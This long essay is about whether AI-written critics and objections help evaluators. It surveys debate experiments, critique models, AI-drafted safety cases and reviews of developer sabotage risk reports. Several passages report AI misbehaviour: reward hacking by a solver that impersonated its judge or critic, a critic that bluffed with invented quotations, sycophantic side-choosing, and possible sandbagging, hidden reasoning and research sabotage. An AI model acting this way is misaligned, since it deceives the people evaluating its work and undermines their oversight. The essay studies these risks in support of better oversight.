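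The three judges that benefited accepted 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before, so they had become better at telling the two apart. In Ma's news-sorting experiment, by contrast, the devil's advocate made people reject more good advice as well as more bad advice. On the programming tasks, adding a second independent consultant did not help the judges as much as debate did, so extra text and computing power don't explain the gain.

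### What made a critic useful

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it classifies solutions better than the judge does from the solution alone, and if the judge treats the critic's claims as something to check.

To measure the first condition, the researchers scored the critic's decisions to agree or disagree in the same way as the judge's verdicts. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was about as good as the judge, slightly worse with gpt-oss and 0.7 points better with the smaller Qwen models. All five critics were better at recognising correct solutions than at producing them, so that skill was not enough to make debate work. The critic had to be able to tell the judge something the judge couldn't have worked out alone.

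The same two judges also checked the problem less often when a critic was present. The gpt-oss judge worked through it in 31% of its correct verdicts, down from 82% without a critic. In shorter versions with only opening statements, the figure fell from 67% to 16%, and for Qwen3-4B it fell from 61% to 25%. These judges tended to summarise the critic's claims instead of testing them. For the programming tasks, the rates come from a sample of about 20 transcripts for each type of outcome.

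These judges did not become less accurate, presumably because they relied on a critic about as good as they were instead of checking for themselves. An evaluator who stopped checking because a scripted skeptic seemed to be doing it for her would have no comparable critic to rely on.

The second condition is harder to establish than the first. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so we can't tell from the data whether either failure alone would have made debate useless. The pairings that benefited from debate also used the more capable models. Because they had only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis.

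Some of their later data also suggest that the successful judges relied heavily on the critic. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post that Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal rewrote in June 2026, reports that the larger Qwen judge's recall (the share of solutions of a given kind that it labels correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because the critic tends to be wrong about the hardest problems. But the researchers suspect "rubber stamping", where the judge simply accepts the critic's verdict, even though this judge almost always appeared to check the solution.

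A judge can also fail to use a good objection. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and colleagues examined 24 debates in which the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had chosen the wrong answer. Twelve were about logic problems, and the judge's reasoning errors caused eleven of those failures. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge hadn't used the objection.

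### The first criticism and the later replies

Most of a fictional dialogue usually consists of replies to the skeptic. In proposer-critic debate, the proposer's replies to the critic made no measurable difference. In the three pairings that benefited from debate, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first statement reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate 94–99% of the time.

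The 2026 post adds three pairings on competition mathematics. Debate beat consultancy on two of them, which brings the total to five out of eight. The macro-F1 scores suggest that some of this advantage came from the harm done by a one-sided defence:

| Judge | Solution only | Solution and further defence | Solution and criticism | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
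| gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

All three judges did worse after the proposer defended its solution at greater length. For gpt-oss-20B, adding a critic only brought the score back to what it was with the solution alone. Only the larger Qwen judge clearly gained from the criticism itself. An author who adds a long defence to an answer may therefore need a good critic just to restore the judge's earlier performance.

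One reader of the post objected that macro-F1 could favour debate because it gives higher scores to judges that accept and reject in more equal numbers. In response, Elasky and colleagues calculated the judges' accuracy on right and wrong solutions separately and averaged the two figures. The five gains remained, ranging from 5.8 to 14.3 points.

The judges in these experiments were all language models, and people may respond differently. Carro and colleagues gave people and models debates about the same set of scientific statements. People became more accurate, but the results for models were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and these models already had many of the facts. Someone checking an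 answer outside her field has more to learn from a critic but may be less able to check its claims.

### Critics trained to find faults

A *critique model* points out faults in another model's output, and a person usually makes the final judgment. Two early projects at OpenAI showed that such models can help people.

In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues trained a model to criticise short summaries by imitating criticisms people had written. People who saw the model's criticisms found about 50% more flaws in summaries than people working alone. The criticisms also helped people find flaws in summaries that human writers had made deliberately misleading. Larger models wrote more helpful criticisms, although their own summaries were harder to criticise.

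In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues trained a model to criticize computer code. People inserted bugs into code that a model had written and then rated criticisms of it, and the researchers used these ratings to reward the critic. Because the bugs were planted, the researchers knew of at least one real fault that a good critic should find. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's criticisms to human ones in 63% of cases. The model also caught more bugs than people paid to review the code.

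The critic also sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. It had no single false-alarm rate, because the researchers could make it report more or fewer problems. When it reported more, it found more real bugs but also invented more false ones. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, and they reported fewer false ones.

The critics that Elasky and colleagues tested in 2026 approved wrong solutions more often than they invented objections to right ones, especially on the logic puzzles. One likely reason is that they were free to agree with a solution, whereas a model trained to report bugs is expected to find some.

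A critic also needs time to think through its objections before raising them. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment ran debates with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but turned off the model's private reasoning to save money. The critic would often announce a flaw, realise that it wasn't one, and go through several more before finding a real error. By then, the researchers say, the judge had become suspicious of the critic. In a dialogue with a simulated critic, an author could produce the same distrust by having the critic raise two foolish objections before a serious one.

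### Why a model may write a weak critic

The most obvious reason is ignorance. If an AI system doesn't know that the town pays a flat fee for electricity, neither its defender nor its skeptic can mention it. A second copy of the model wouldn't help with that, but it can help with mistakes the model is able to recognise. The proposers in the five original pairings solved 60–74% of the problems, and the same models scored 76–91% when judging whether a solution was right. A model can evidently catch many of its own errors if it has a separate turn to look for them.

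It is unclear whether a critic from a different developer would catch more. In every pairing, the proposer, critic and judge came from the same model family, so they could have shared blind spots. Elasky and colleagues expected they did, but had not yet tested other combinations.

A model may also recognise a flaw but fail to put it into words. Saunders and colleagues compared how well their models judged summaries with how well they criticised them, and concluded that even large models had relevant knowledge they did not express as criticism. The skeptic in a dialogue could therefore fail to mention flaws that the model writing the dialogue recognises.

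Models may also argue less well for things they don't believe. This would matter here because a model that believes its answer has to write a skeptic who disputes it. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas. They counted an answer as a model's belief if the model gave it consistently. They asked four models each of 300 questions five times, then asked reworded versions. They dropped every question on which any model was inconsistent, which left 145.

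The models then debated each other with a weaker model as judge, and they were more persuasive when they argued for positions they believed. This supports the idea that a simulated critic will be weak when its author sincerely believes the answer being criticized. An honest but mistaken author would then write a weak critic when the reader most needs a strong one.

But the same study found evidence for the opposite view. Another model, GPT-5, compared pairs of arguments that one debater had written on the same question, one for its own belief and one against it. GPT-5 tended to rate the argument against the belief more highly, particularly for clarity and relevance. Having to defend a position it disagrees with may make a model argue more carefully.

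These two results may conflict because of the judge, which was also a language model and may have already agreed with the debaters about many of the dilemmas. In some dilemmas, one option was also plainly better, so the side the models believed was easier to defend. Either would help debaters win with positions they believed, even if their arguments were no better. I think the experiment is weak evidence that models write poor arguments against their own beliefs. It also used questions without right answers, so it can't show whether a critic arguing against its own beliefs misses more factual errors.

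When the models could choose a side and were given a description of a judge with the opposite opinion, they also tended to choose the judge's side over their own belief. An AI system with information about what its reader hopes to hear could similarly give its skeptic objections that the reader already finds unconvincing.

### Rewarding an author for approval

Training can weaken a simulated critic even if the model could state the decisive objection well. Developers often train models by rewarding answers that people, or models standing in for them, rate highly. If the answer is a dialogue, the reward depends on the whole conversation, including the skeptic's part.

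Suppose a developer trains a model on questions like the council's and keeps dialogues in proportion to how often readers approve of them. At first, the skeptic mentions the flat fee in 20% of the dialogues that recommend the lamps. Readers approve of 30% of those dialogues and 70% of the others. The skeptic mentions the fee in about 10% of the dialogues after one round of training, 4% after two, and 2% after three. These numbers are invented, but the skeptic's detection rate will fall whenever readers approve less often of the dialogues that mention the fee, even if nobody intends it.

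The same reward could also improve the model. If readers approved more than 70% of the dialogues that mentioned the fee and advised *against* the lamps, training would favour those instead. The outcome depends on whether it is easier for the model to find the right answer or to make a wrong one look good.

In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that training models with reinforcement learning from human feedback made them better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. People had a few minutes to check each answer. After the training, they accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and by 18 points on programming problems. The study used ordinary answers with no simulated critic, but there is no reason to expect the same training to affect a skeptic's lines differently from the rest of a dialogue.

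*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that learned something close to a simulated critic. The researchers trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve hard mathematics problems, and a weaker Gemini model rewarded the solutions it judged correct. The researchers knew the right answers but did not use them in this training. As training went on, the judge approved more solutions while the share of correct ones fell. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits errors in how it is rewarded.

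One of the solver's tricks was to add commentary in the voice of the judge or of "Bob", the critic in the debate version of the experiment. About 90% of its solutions contained such impersonations 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge examined the solutions less and less carefully, and its written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

This is the most direct evidence that rewarding a model for approval can lead it to invent an evaluator who takes its side. But Kenton and colleagues do not report how often the solver impersonated Bob rather than the judge, or how much the impersonation contributed to its success. The solver also used authoritative language, skipped steps and declared some problems flawed. A person would probably notice a verdict inserted into the solution she was marking, though she might not object to a well-written skeptic.

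Kenton and colleagues also found that learning to convince the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics did. They suggest this is because a trick that exploits a judge's weakness works on almost any question, while each mathematical skill helps with only some. An AI author that finds one reliable way to lose an argument gracefully could likewise use it on every topic.

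### Rewarding a critic for winning

In the debate version, Kenton and colleagues trained a single model to play both the solver and a real critic. The critic earned whatever share of the reward the solver lost. The solver stopped impersonating other people, and the judge remained good at recognising correct solutions for much longer. At its best, the solver reached 74.7% accuracy, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The gain of about two points matters less than the absence of a decline after the peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

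In early trials, the critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for long arguments, writing longer and longer criticisms until it won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues had to limit its criticisms to between 50 and 150 words, which left it less room to explain subtle errors.

Telling the critic to be honest didn't work either. Under one set of instructions, the critic was an "Honest Broker" that was supposed to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because conceding lowered its reward. Rewarding an independent critic for winning encourages it to object to everything, whereas a simulated critic rewarded for approval has an incentive not to object to anything that matters. If a critic always objects, the evaluator has to assess the objections on their merits, as in Carro's debates.

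Catching a deceptive critic is harder when the judge is weak. In one experiment, Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The critic then learned to bluff. It made up quotations from the solution, claimed that the solver had misread the question, and wrote in capital letters, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply helped refocus the judge on the mathematics. So although replies added nothing in proposer-critic debate, they can be useful when a critic has learned to deceive a judge that can't detect the deception alone.

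According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and others found a more troubling pattern in a similar experiment in 2026. The solver became more accurate, but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections. That may be acceptable to a developer who only wants a better solver, but it isn't acceptable to an evaluator who has to rely on the exchange to decide whether a particular answer is right.

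Researchers disagree about whether training the critic is worthwhile. In 2024, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported a benefit from training debaters, after an earlier attempt had found no significant benefit. Kenton and colleagues found that critics which did not train alongside the solver were no better than having no critic. Arcadia Alignment found the opposite in a test that did not train the models. The researchers generated 50 solutions to each of 28 problems and 50 criticisms of each solution, then selected those that did best with a weak judge.

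When Arcadia Alignment selected solutions by the judge's approval alone, accuracy fell on one set of programming problems. Adding a critic prevented this, but also selecting the most effective criticisms brought no significant further gain. The difference from Kenton's results may be due to the amount of optimization pressure on the solver. Arcadia Alignment's solver could only choose among solutions the model already tended to write, while Kenton's could learn new ways to win approval over a long training run, and an untrained critic may not have kept up.

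### Judges with predictable weaknesses

Researchers call it *judge hacking* when debaters learn to exploit a judge's errors. Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues argued in 2026 that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and that varied juries might reduce the risk. Carro and colleagues, who summarise that argument, tested juries of language models. Increasing a jury from three models to seven did not make it more accurate. Discussion improved the accuracy of seven varied judges from 58% to 64%, but it did not help seven copies of one model. In juries of copies, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more readily than wrong ones. A larger audience therefore offers little protection if its members all make the same errors.

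Human judges have predictable weaknesses too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read a debate between two AI systems about who committed the crime in a detective story. One system accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, and neither could invent evidence. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known bias. They made the arguments longer, filled them with jargon, added logical fallacies, or repeated information from the opening statement so that it would dominate readers' first impressions.

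On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). A guilty verdict against the real culprit was therefore about 17 points more likely when the rewriting favoured his accuser than when it favoured the other side. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was reliable on its own.

An author who writes both voices can use the same tricks, and no opponent can use them against him. He can give the defender longer speeches and technical vocabulary, and keep the skeptic's lines short and plain. Liu and colleagues may have found a larger effect than ordinary eloquence would produce, because they kept a rewritten debate only if it had changed the verdict of at least one of six language models. Training selects arguments in much the same way, by keeping those that have already swayed a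 judge.

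## Objections inside AI-written safety arguments

Engineers often have to write a *safety case* before anyone may use a new aircraft, reactor or railway signal. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. (Engineers call it an *assurance case* when it also covers properties such as security.) Many safety cases now include objections to their own reasoning, along with answers. If the same person or model writes the argument, the objections and the answers, the safety case contains a simulated critic, even though it doesn't look like a conversation. The evaluator may be a regulator, or an executive deciding whether to release an AI model, and her mistakes can lead to deaths.

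### How engineers record doubts

A safety case starts from one broad claim. Its author divides that claim into narrower ones until evidence, such as a test result, can support each one directly. The author also gives an argument for why the narrower claims together establish the broad one.

Suppose the town council has bought its LED lamps and now wants an AI system to dim them when the streets are empty. The broad claim is that dimming will not make the streets more dangerous. The narrower claims are that the sensors detect people and vehicles, that the lamps brighten in time, and that they return to full brightness if anything fails. The main evidence is a six-month trial on twelve streets, which had no more accidents than usual.

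A *defeater* is a doubt that would undermine a step of a safety case if it held. *Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein) proposed using defeaters to decide how much confidence a safety case deserves. In this approach, called *eliminative argumentation*, engineers list the reasons a claim could be false and try to rule them out. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) defines confidence as "absence of doubt", so confidence grows as engineers eliminate doubts. Some defeaters contradict a claim, as an unnoticed hazard would contradict a claim of safety. Others are doubts about the evidence, or about the step from the evidence to the claim. Doubts that engineers can't rule out stay in the document as residual risks.

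Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, ask engineers to build *countercases*, which argue against the claims, to reduce confirmation bias. A countercase resembles the opposing half of a contrastive explanation, because its author must argue that the system is unsafe. According to *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (2024), engineers can develop any doubt into a smaller case that confirms or refutes it, and keep the result on record for later assessors.

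### A finished list with the decisive doubt missing

Suppose the council asks an AI system to write the safety case for dimming, and the system includes this list of defeaters.

| Doubt | Answer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor might fail. | The lamp switches to full brightness, as it did in 200 tests. | Closed |
| The network might go down. | Each lamp can work from its own sensor. | Closed |
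| The sensors might miss cyclists. | They noticed 498 of 500 in the trial. | Closed |
| The accident figures might be incomplete. | They match police and hospital records. | Closed |

Every answer is true. But the trial ran from April to September, when the evenings are light and the roads are rarely icy, so it provides little evidence about a dark, wet December. The list omits this doubt because nobody raised it.

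If the council measured confidence by the share of listed doubts with good answers, it would be 100% confident. Because the system writes both the doubts and the answers, it could add twenty trivial doubts, answer those too, and leave the council just as confident.

More careful arithmetic has the same limitation. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied Assurance 2.0 to part of an argument that an AI model could not help anyone carry out serious cyberattacks. The fragment had seven components, and the claim needed all of them. To be 95% confident in the claim, they had to be about 99.3% confident in each component:

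0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

This calculation assumes the components are independent, and the requirement could be less strict if several separate arguments supported one claim. It also covers only the stated components. A separate 20% chance that the authors had overlooked a decisive doubt would lower overall confidence from 95% to about 76%.

Barrett and colleagues also propose getting the probabilities from a panel of language models that play the experts. They value this because other people can reproduce the result. But a reproducible panel is not necessarily independent, because its models may overlook the same thing every time.

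### The Nimrod safety case

People wrote a misleading safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft long before language models could write one. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod, XV230, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The safety case had taken nearly four years to write and had cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems wrote it with a Ministry of Defence project team, and another company, QinetiQ, was the independent adviser.

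In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that competent work would have prevented the accident. The people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

According to the inquiry's executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards in the Nimrod safety case "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". These unresolved hazards included the risk of fire around a hot-air duct, the probable source of ignition on XV230. The ministry's team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully or properly appointing an independent safety adviser. QinetiQ also signed off without having read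 the reports.

The Nimrod case listed the decisive doubt, and a close reader could have seen that it was unresolved. A language model would be unlikely to leave 40% of its list unfinished. It could write a fluent answer to every hazard in minutes, which would hide the kind of gaps that a careful reader could have found in the Nimrod reports.

Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes the Nimrod safety case as an exercise in paperwork rather than analysis. It quotes Lord Cullen, who led an inquiry into a British rail crash, as saying that safety cases should be "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves". AI developers may be drifting towards treating safety cases as paperwork too. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises safety cases for advanced AI because researchers often design them to justify a finished system at deployment.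 In older industries, engineers are supposed to use the case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. An AI system told to "write a safety case for this product" likewise starts from the conclusion that the product is safe.

### What language models find

In *CoDefeater*, Gohar and Lutz (2024) tested whether a language model could find the doubts, called defeaters, that experts had found in two safety cases. The first covered the equipment that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams, and had 61 claims and 103 defeaters. The second covered a drone's battery, and had 6 claims and 20 defeaters. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 one claim at a time and asked for every defeater it could find.

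In both cases, the model fully matched more than half of the experts' defeaters, partly matched more than a third, and missed fewer than 15%. A partial match may leave out the part that matters, so the detection rate could be from just over half to about 85%, depending on how many partial matches are counted.

The 17 complete misses tended to be doubts about unstated assumptions. One claim about the collider relied on equipment that monitored for the loss of a 10 MHz signal. The experts asked whether this was the right signal to monitor, a question missing from the model's objections. The missing doubt about the lamp trial is of the same kind, because the case relies on the unstated assumption that summer results apply in winter.

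GPT-3.5 also generated five realistic defeaters that the drone experts had missed, including attacks by birds. Other suggestions were repetitive or far-fetched, but Gohar and Lutz did not report how many, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

Even the detection rate may be too high. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), Graydon and Lehman of NASA point out that the collider's safety case was public before the model's training ended, so the model may have been reproducing it. They found 14 works on language models and safety cases, and concluded that none had shown that the models were effective for safety-case work.

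In a study reported in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025), eight practitioners added about 32% of the model's suggested defeaters to their safety cases. About 23% of the defeaters came only from people and about 30% only from the model, which suggests that each can find some that the other misses. In a separate assessment of 171 defeaters, about 5% were beyond repair and about 52% gave concrete details of what the problem was, where it arose and why it mattered.

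Viger argues that a model's errors are fairly safe here because they "create false doubt rather than false confidence". This is true when an engineer reads the raw suggestions and throws out the bad ones, but it may not be true of a finished safety case. A false doubt is usually easy to answer, and once the author has answered it, it works like a hollow man because it looks like one more objection the system has survived.

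Weak objections also use up a reviewer's time. Suppose one answer on the list is badly wrong and the reviewer can check ten answers at random. She has a 50% chance of finding the error in a list of 20 and a 10% chance in a list of 100. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, warns of this "swamping" and adds that generating defeaters can be somewhat addictive and displace actual thinking.

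Reviewers may not agree on which objections are good. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, compared the marks that two experts had given to Viger's defeaters. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree, ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. In the worst comparison, the experts gave the same mark to 42 of 75 defeaters (56%), compared with 57% expected by chance. Chance agreement was high because both experts gave most defeaters full marks.

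Rohlinger and colleagues trained a program to do the marking more consistently. But the program and the experts assessed whether a defeater was specific and reasonable, and a defeater can be both without having any bearing on whether the system is safe.

### Estimating how many doubts are missing

Bloomfield tried to estimate how many defeaters two models had missed. He borrowed a method that ecologists use to count fish. They catch and tag n₁ fish, release them, and later catch n₂. If m of the second catch have tags, the estimated number of fish in the lake is

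N = n₁n₂ / m

The overlap between two models' lists of defeaters can help estimate how many defeaters both models missed. If each model lists 20 and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40. The lists contain 30 different defeaters, so about ten are missing. Bloomfield asked ChatGPT and Gemini for defeaters to a safety case from a real engineering project. From about 40 defeaters, he estimated a total of about 70, a figure he calls speculative. The models also missed the defeater he considered most important, although they found the general class it belonged to.

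The formula assumes that the two searches are independent, and Bloomfield notes that searches by models with similar training data are not. Suppose the two lists of 20 had 16 defeaters in common because the models are similar. The formula would estimate 25 defeaters in total, and the lists would contain 24 of them, so only one would seem to be missing. Two copies of one model could therefore make a search look almost complete when both had missed the same defeaters.

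### Models that draft the whole case

Models can also draft the safety case itself. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (2026) reports that most such systems rely on the model's training data instead of documents about the product. The resulting arguments have the right form but may be unsound or contradict the facts. The safety case for the lamps could have these faults if the model was trained on general information about street lighting but had no access to the dates of the trial.

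There is some evidence that a model checks its work better when it has to look for faults in it. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), researchers asked AI agents to estimate the probability that they had completed a task. Gemini's estimates averaged 77%, but it had succeeded 22% of the time. Asking agents to look for bugs in the work tended to give the best-calibrated estimates, though the agents remained overconfident. A simulated critic that is actually told to find faults is therefore probably better than none, but its approval is still weak evidence that a safety argument is sound.

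A limited search found no experiment that measured whether AI-written defeaters make reviewers more confident in a safety case or more likely to approve an unsafe one. Graydon and Lehman call for experiments on reviewers because nobody knows how well people supervise a model's argument, which is a different task from writing one.

### Risk reports at AI developers

There is limited public evidence that AI systems already write safety arguments. Viger reports that Critical Systems Labs, a Canadian safety company, has added AI-generated defeaters (possible objections to an argument) to its software for writing assurance cases. Graydon and Lehman quote a US aviation regulator's plan suggesting that software could generate certification documents automatically. AI developers also publish risk reports about their own models, but a limited search found no statement of how much of the text, if any,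 an AI system drafted.

These reports are still useful evidence on the related question of how well developers answer objections to their own arguments. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a very low but not negligible risk that the company's deployed models might act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published two reviews alongside the report, one by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, from a separate team inside the company, and one by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

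A model might deliberately do badly on tests to hide its abilities, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Bowman and colleagues raised this possibility but argued that sandbagging would rarely serve the model's aims, since a model that seems more capable gets more important work and so more chances to cause harm. A simulated skeptic might have conceded at this point in a dialogue. METR, an outside reviewer, rejected the argument in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), because a model could gain by concealing its abilities while it waited for a better opportunity, or by misleading researchers about long-term trends.

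METR classed that disagreement as minor. It disagreed more significantly with the argument that Claude Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought the model might pursue bad goals through simple, almost instinctive reasoning that it never wrote down, so the report's conclusions about the model's behaviour and about how well monitoring would work might be stated too confidently. METR still agreed that the overall risk was low.

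An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three significant and nine minor. Some of the final issues were new, so the difference is not an exact count of corrections. But Anthropic addressed many of the earlier issues, so the outside review evidently improved the report and found several significant problems that had been missed.

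METR had far more information than an ordinary reader because Anthropic gave it the unredacted report, internal evidence and interviews with staff. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its assessment depended on, although it could not publish the answers. METR could not verify many of Anthropic's statements and had to assume good faith.

METR also read a draft of the internal review. This probably saved time, but the overlap between the two reviews therefore can't be used in Bloomfield's formula. If the two teams had worked separately and found mostly different problems, readers would have had reason to suspect that many more remained.

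METR continued this work in March 2026, when it reviewed two successive versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). It saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. In May, METR published a review of Anthropic's argument about the risks of automating AI research.

A reviewer who starts from a developer's argument may miss risks that the developer didn't mention. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) avoids part of this problem because METR itself assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR could choose the questions, but it still needed the companies to take part.

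### A safety case that depends on AI critics

In the future, AI critics might be part of the evidence that an AI system is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl et al., 2025) outlines a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. The company would train the agent through debate with an AI critic.

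The case rests on four claims: the agent has become good at debate, being good at debate implies that it is mostly honest, it stays honest during use, and the company can tolerate the remaining errors.

For these claims to hold, the critic must find the objections that would defeat a false answer, and a judge who knows less must be able to recognise that they are right. Training must also explore enough possible objections. If the critic, by accident or on purpose, never tries the objection that would expose a certain kind of lie, the agent can keep winning with that lie while both sides appear to debate well. The critic advantage that Elasky and colleagues measured is a much weaker condition, because a critic can be better than the judge and still miss many faults.

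To meet these conditions, a company would need evidence that the critic would have won if the agent had been lying. Publishing transcripts in which the critic lost would not be enough. Buhl and colleagues say their own argument "is not strong with current techniques", and they show unusually clearly what it still lacks.

### What reviewers can ask for

The simplest precaution is to disclose who wrote each objection. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) presents a standard form for recording where a doubt came from, whether a person or a program raised it, any reason for dismissing it, and what risk remains. In the paper's example, disagreement between a drone's sensors delayed manoeuvres to avoid other aircraft in two of eight test flights, so a reader can see that the doubt came from experience rather than an author's imagination. Cards for the council's four doubts would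 show that the system that wrote the safety case also wrote every objection.

Filling in the cards takes time, and no user study has yet tested whether they help. Reviewers also can't tell much from a name about how hard someone searched. Gohar and colleagues warn that authors could still choose, omit or misclassify doubts to make a system look robust, a practice called "defeater hacking". Disclosure could also lead reviewers to ignore good objections from a machine, as some senior group members did in the experiment by Lee and colleagues.

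An independent critic offers better protection. Barrett and colleagues recommend that people from outside the company attack its safety case, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. This takes expert time and requires access to confidential material. The critic may also be independent in name only, as QinetiQ was when it failed to read the Nimrod reports. After the inquiry, Britain set up a separate regulator for military aviation, according to DE&S, the defence ministry's procurement organisation.

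Outside critics shouldn't replace the developer's own search for dangers. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* explains that Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be short, written in-house, and called "Risk Cases". Writing them in-house makes the engineers who run a system think about its dangers themselves. A company that has a language model write both the argument and the objections loses that benefit, even if the text is good.

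Researchers could measure how often a critic finds real faults by planting flaws in safety cases that experts have already examined. Disclosure and independence don't show this. Researchers could delete a known defeater or weaken a piece of evidence, then check whether the critic finds the flaw. They would also need to include sound cases to measure the false-alarm rate.

Estimating a critic's detection rate precisely requires planting many flaws. If a critic finds 16 out of 20, its detection rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. To show with 95% confidence that it finds at least 95% of such flaws, it would have to find 59 out of 59. Experts would have to create the flaws and make sure that nobody mistook an altered safety case for the real one. The result would apply only to flaws like those the experts planted. A critic could catch most altered test results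 and still miss an unstated assumption, as GPT-3.5 often did.

Developers can also publish the objections they have not answered. Eliminative argumentation already includes a way to record these, and METR's review made several public. But unanswered objections tend to make a message less persuasive, and some could reveal commercial secrets or help attackers. A developer could also publish only harmless objections and gain credibility for seeming candid. Publication does nothing if nobody reads the list. The Nimrod reports recorded the fatal hazard as open, so a regulator should require a named person to accept each open risk before the system goes into use.

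Graydon and Lehman suggest an alternative that needs no AI system. If models have learned common patterns of doubt from their training data, engineers could put the same patterns in a checklist. A councillor could then ask a question such as "Did the trial cover every season?" before reading any of the answers.
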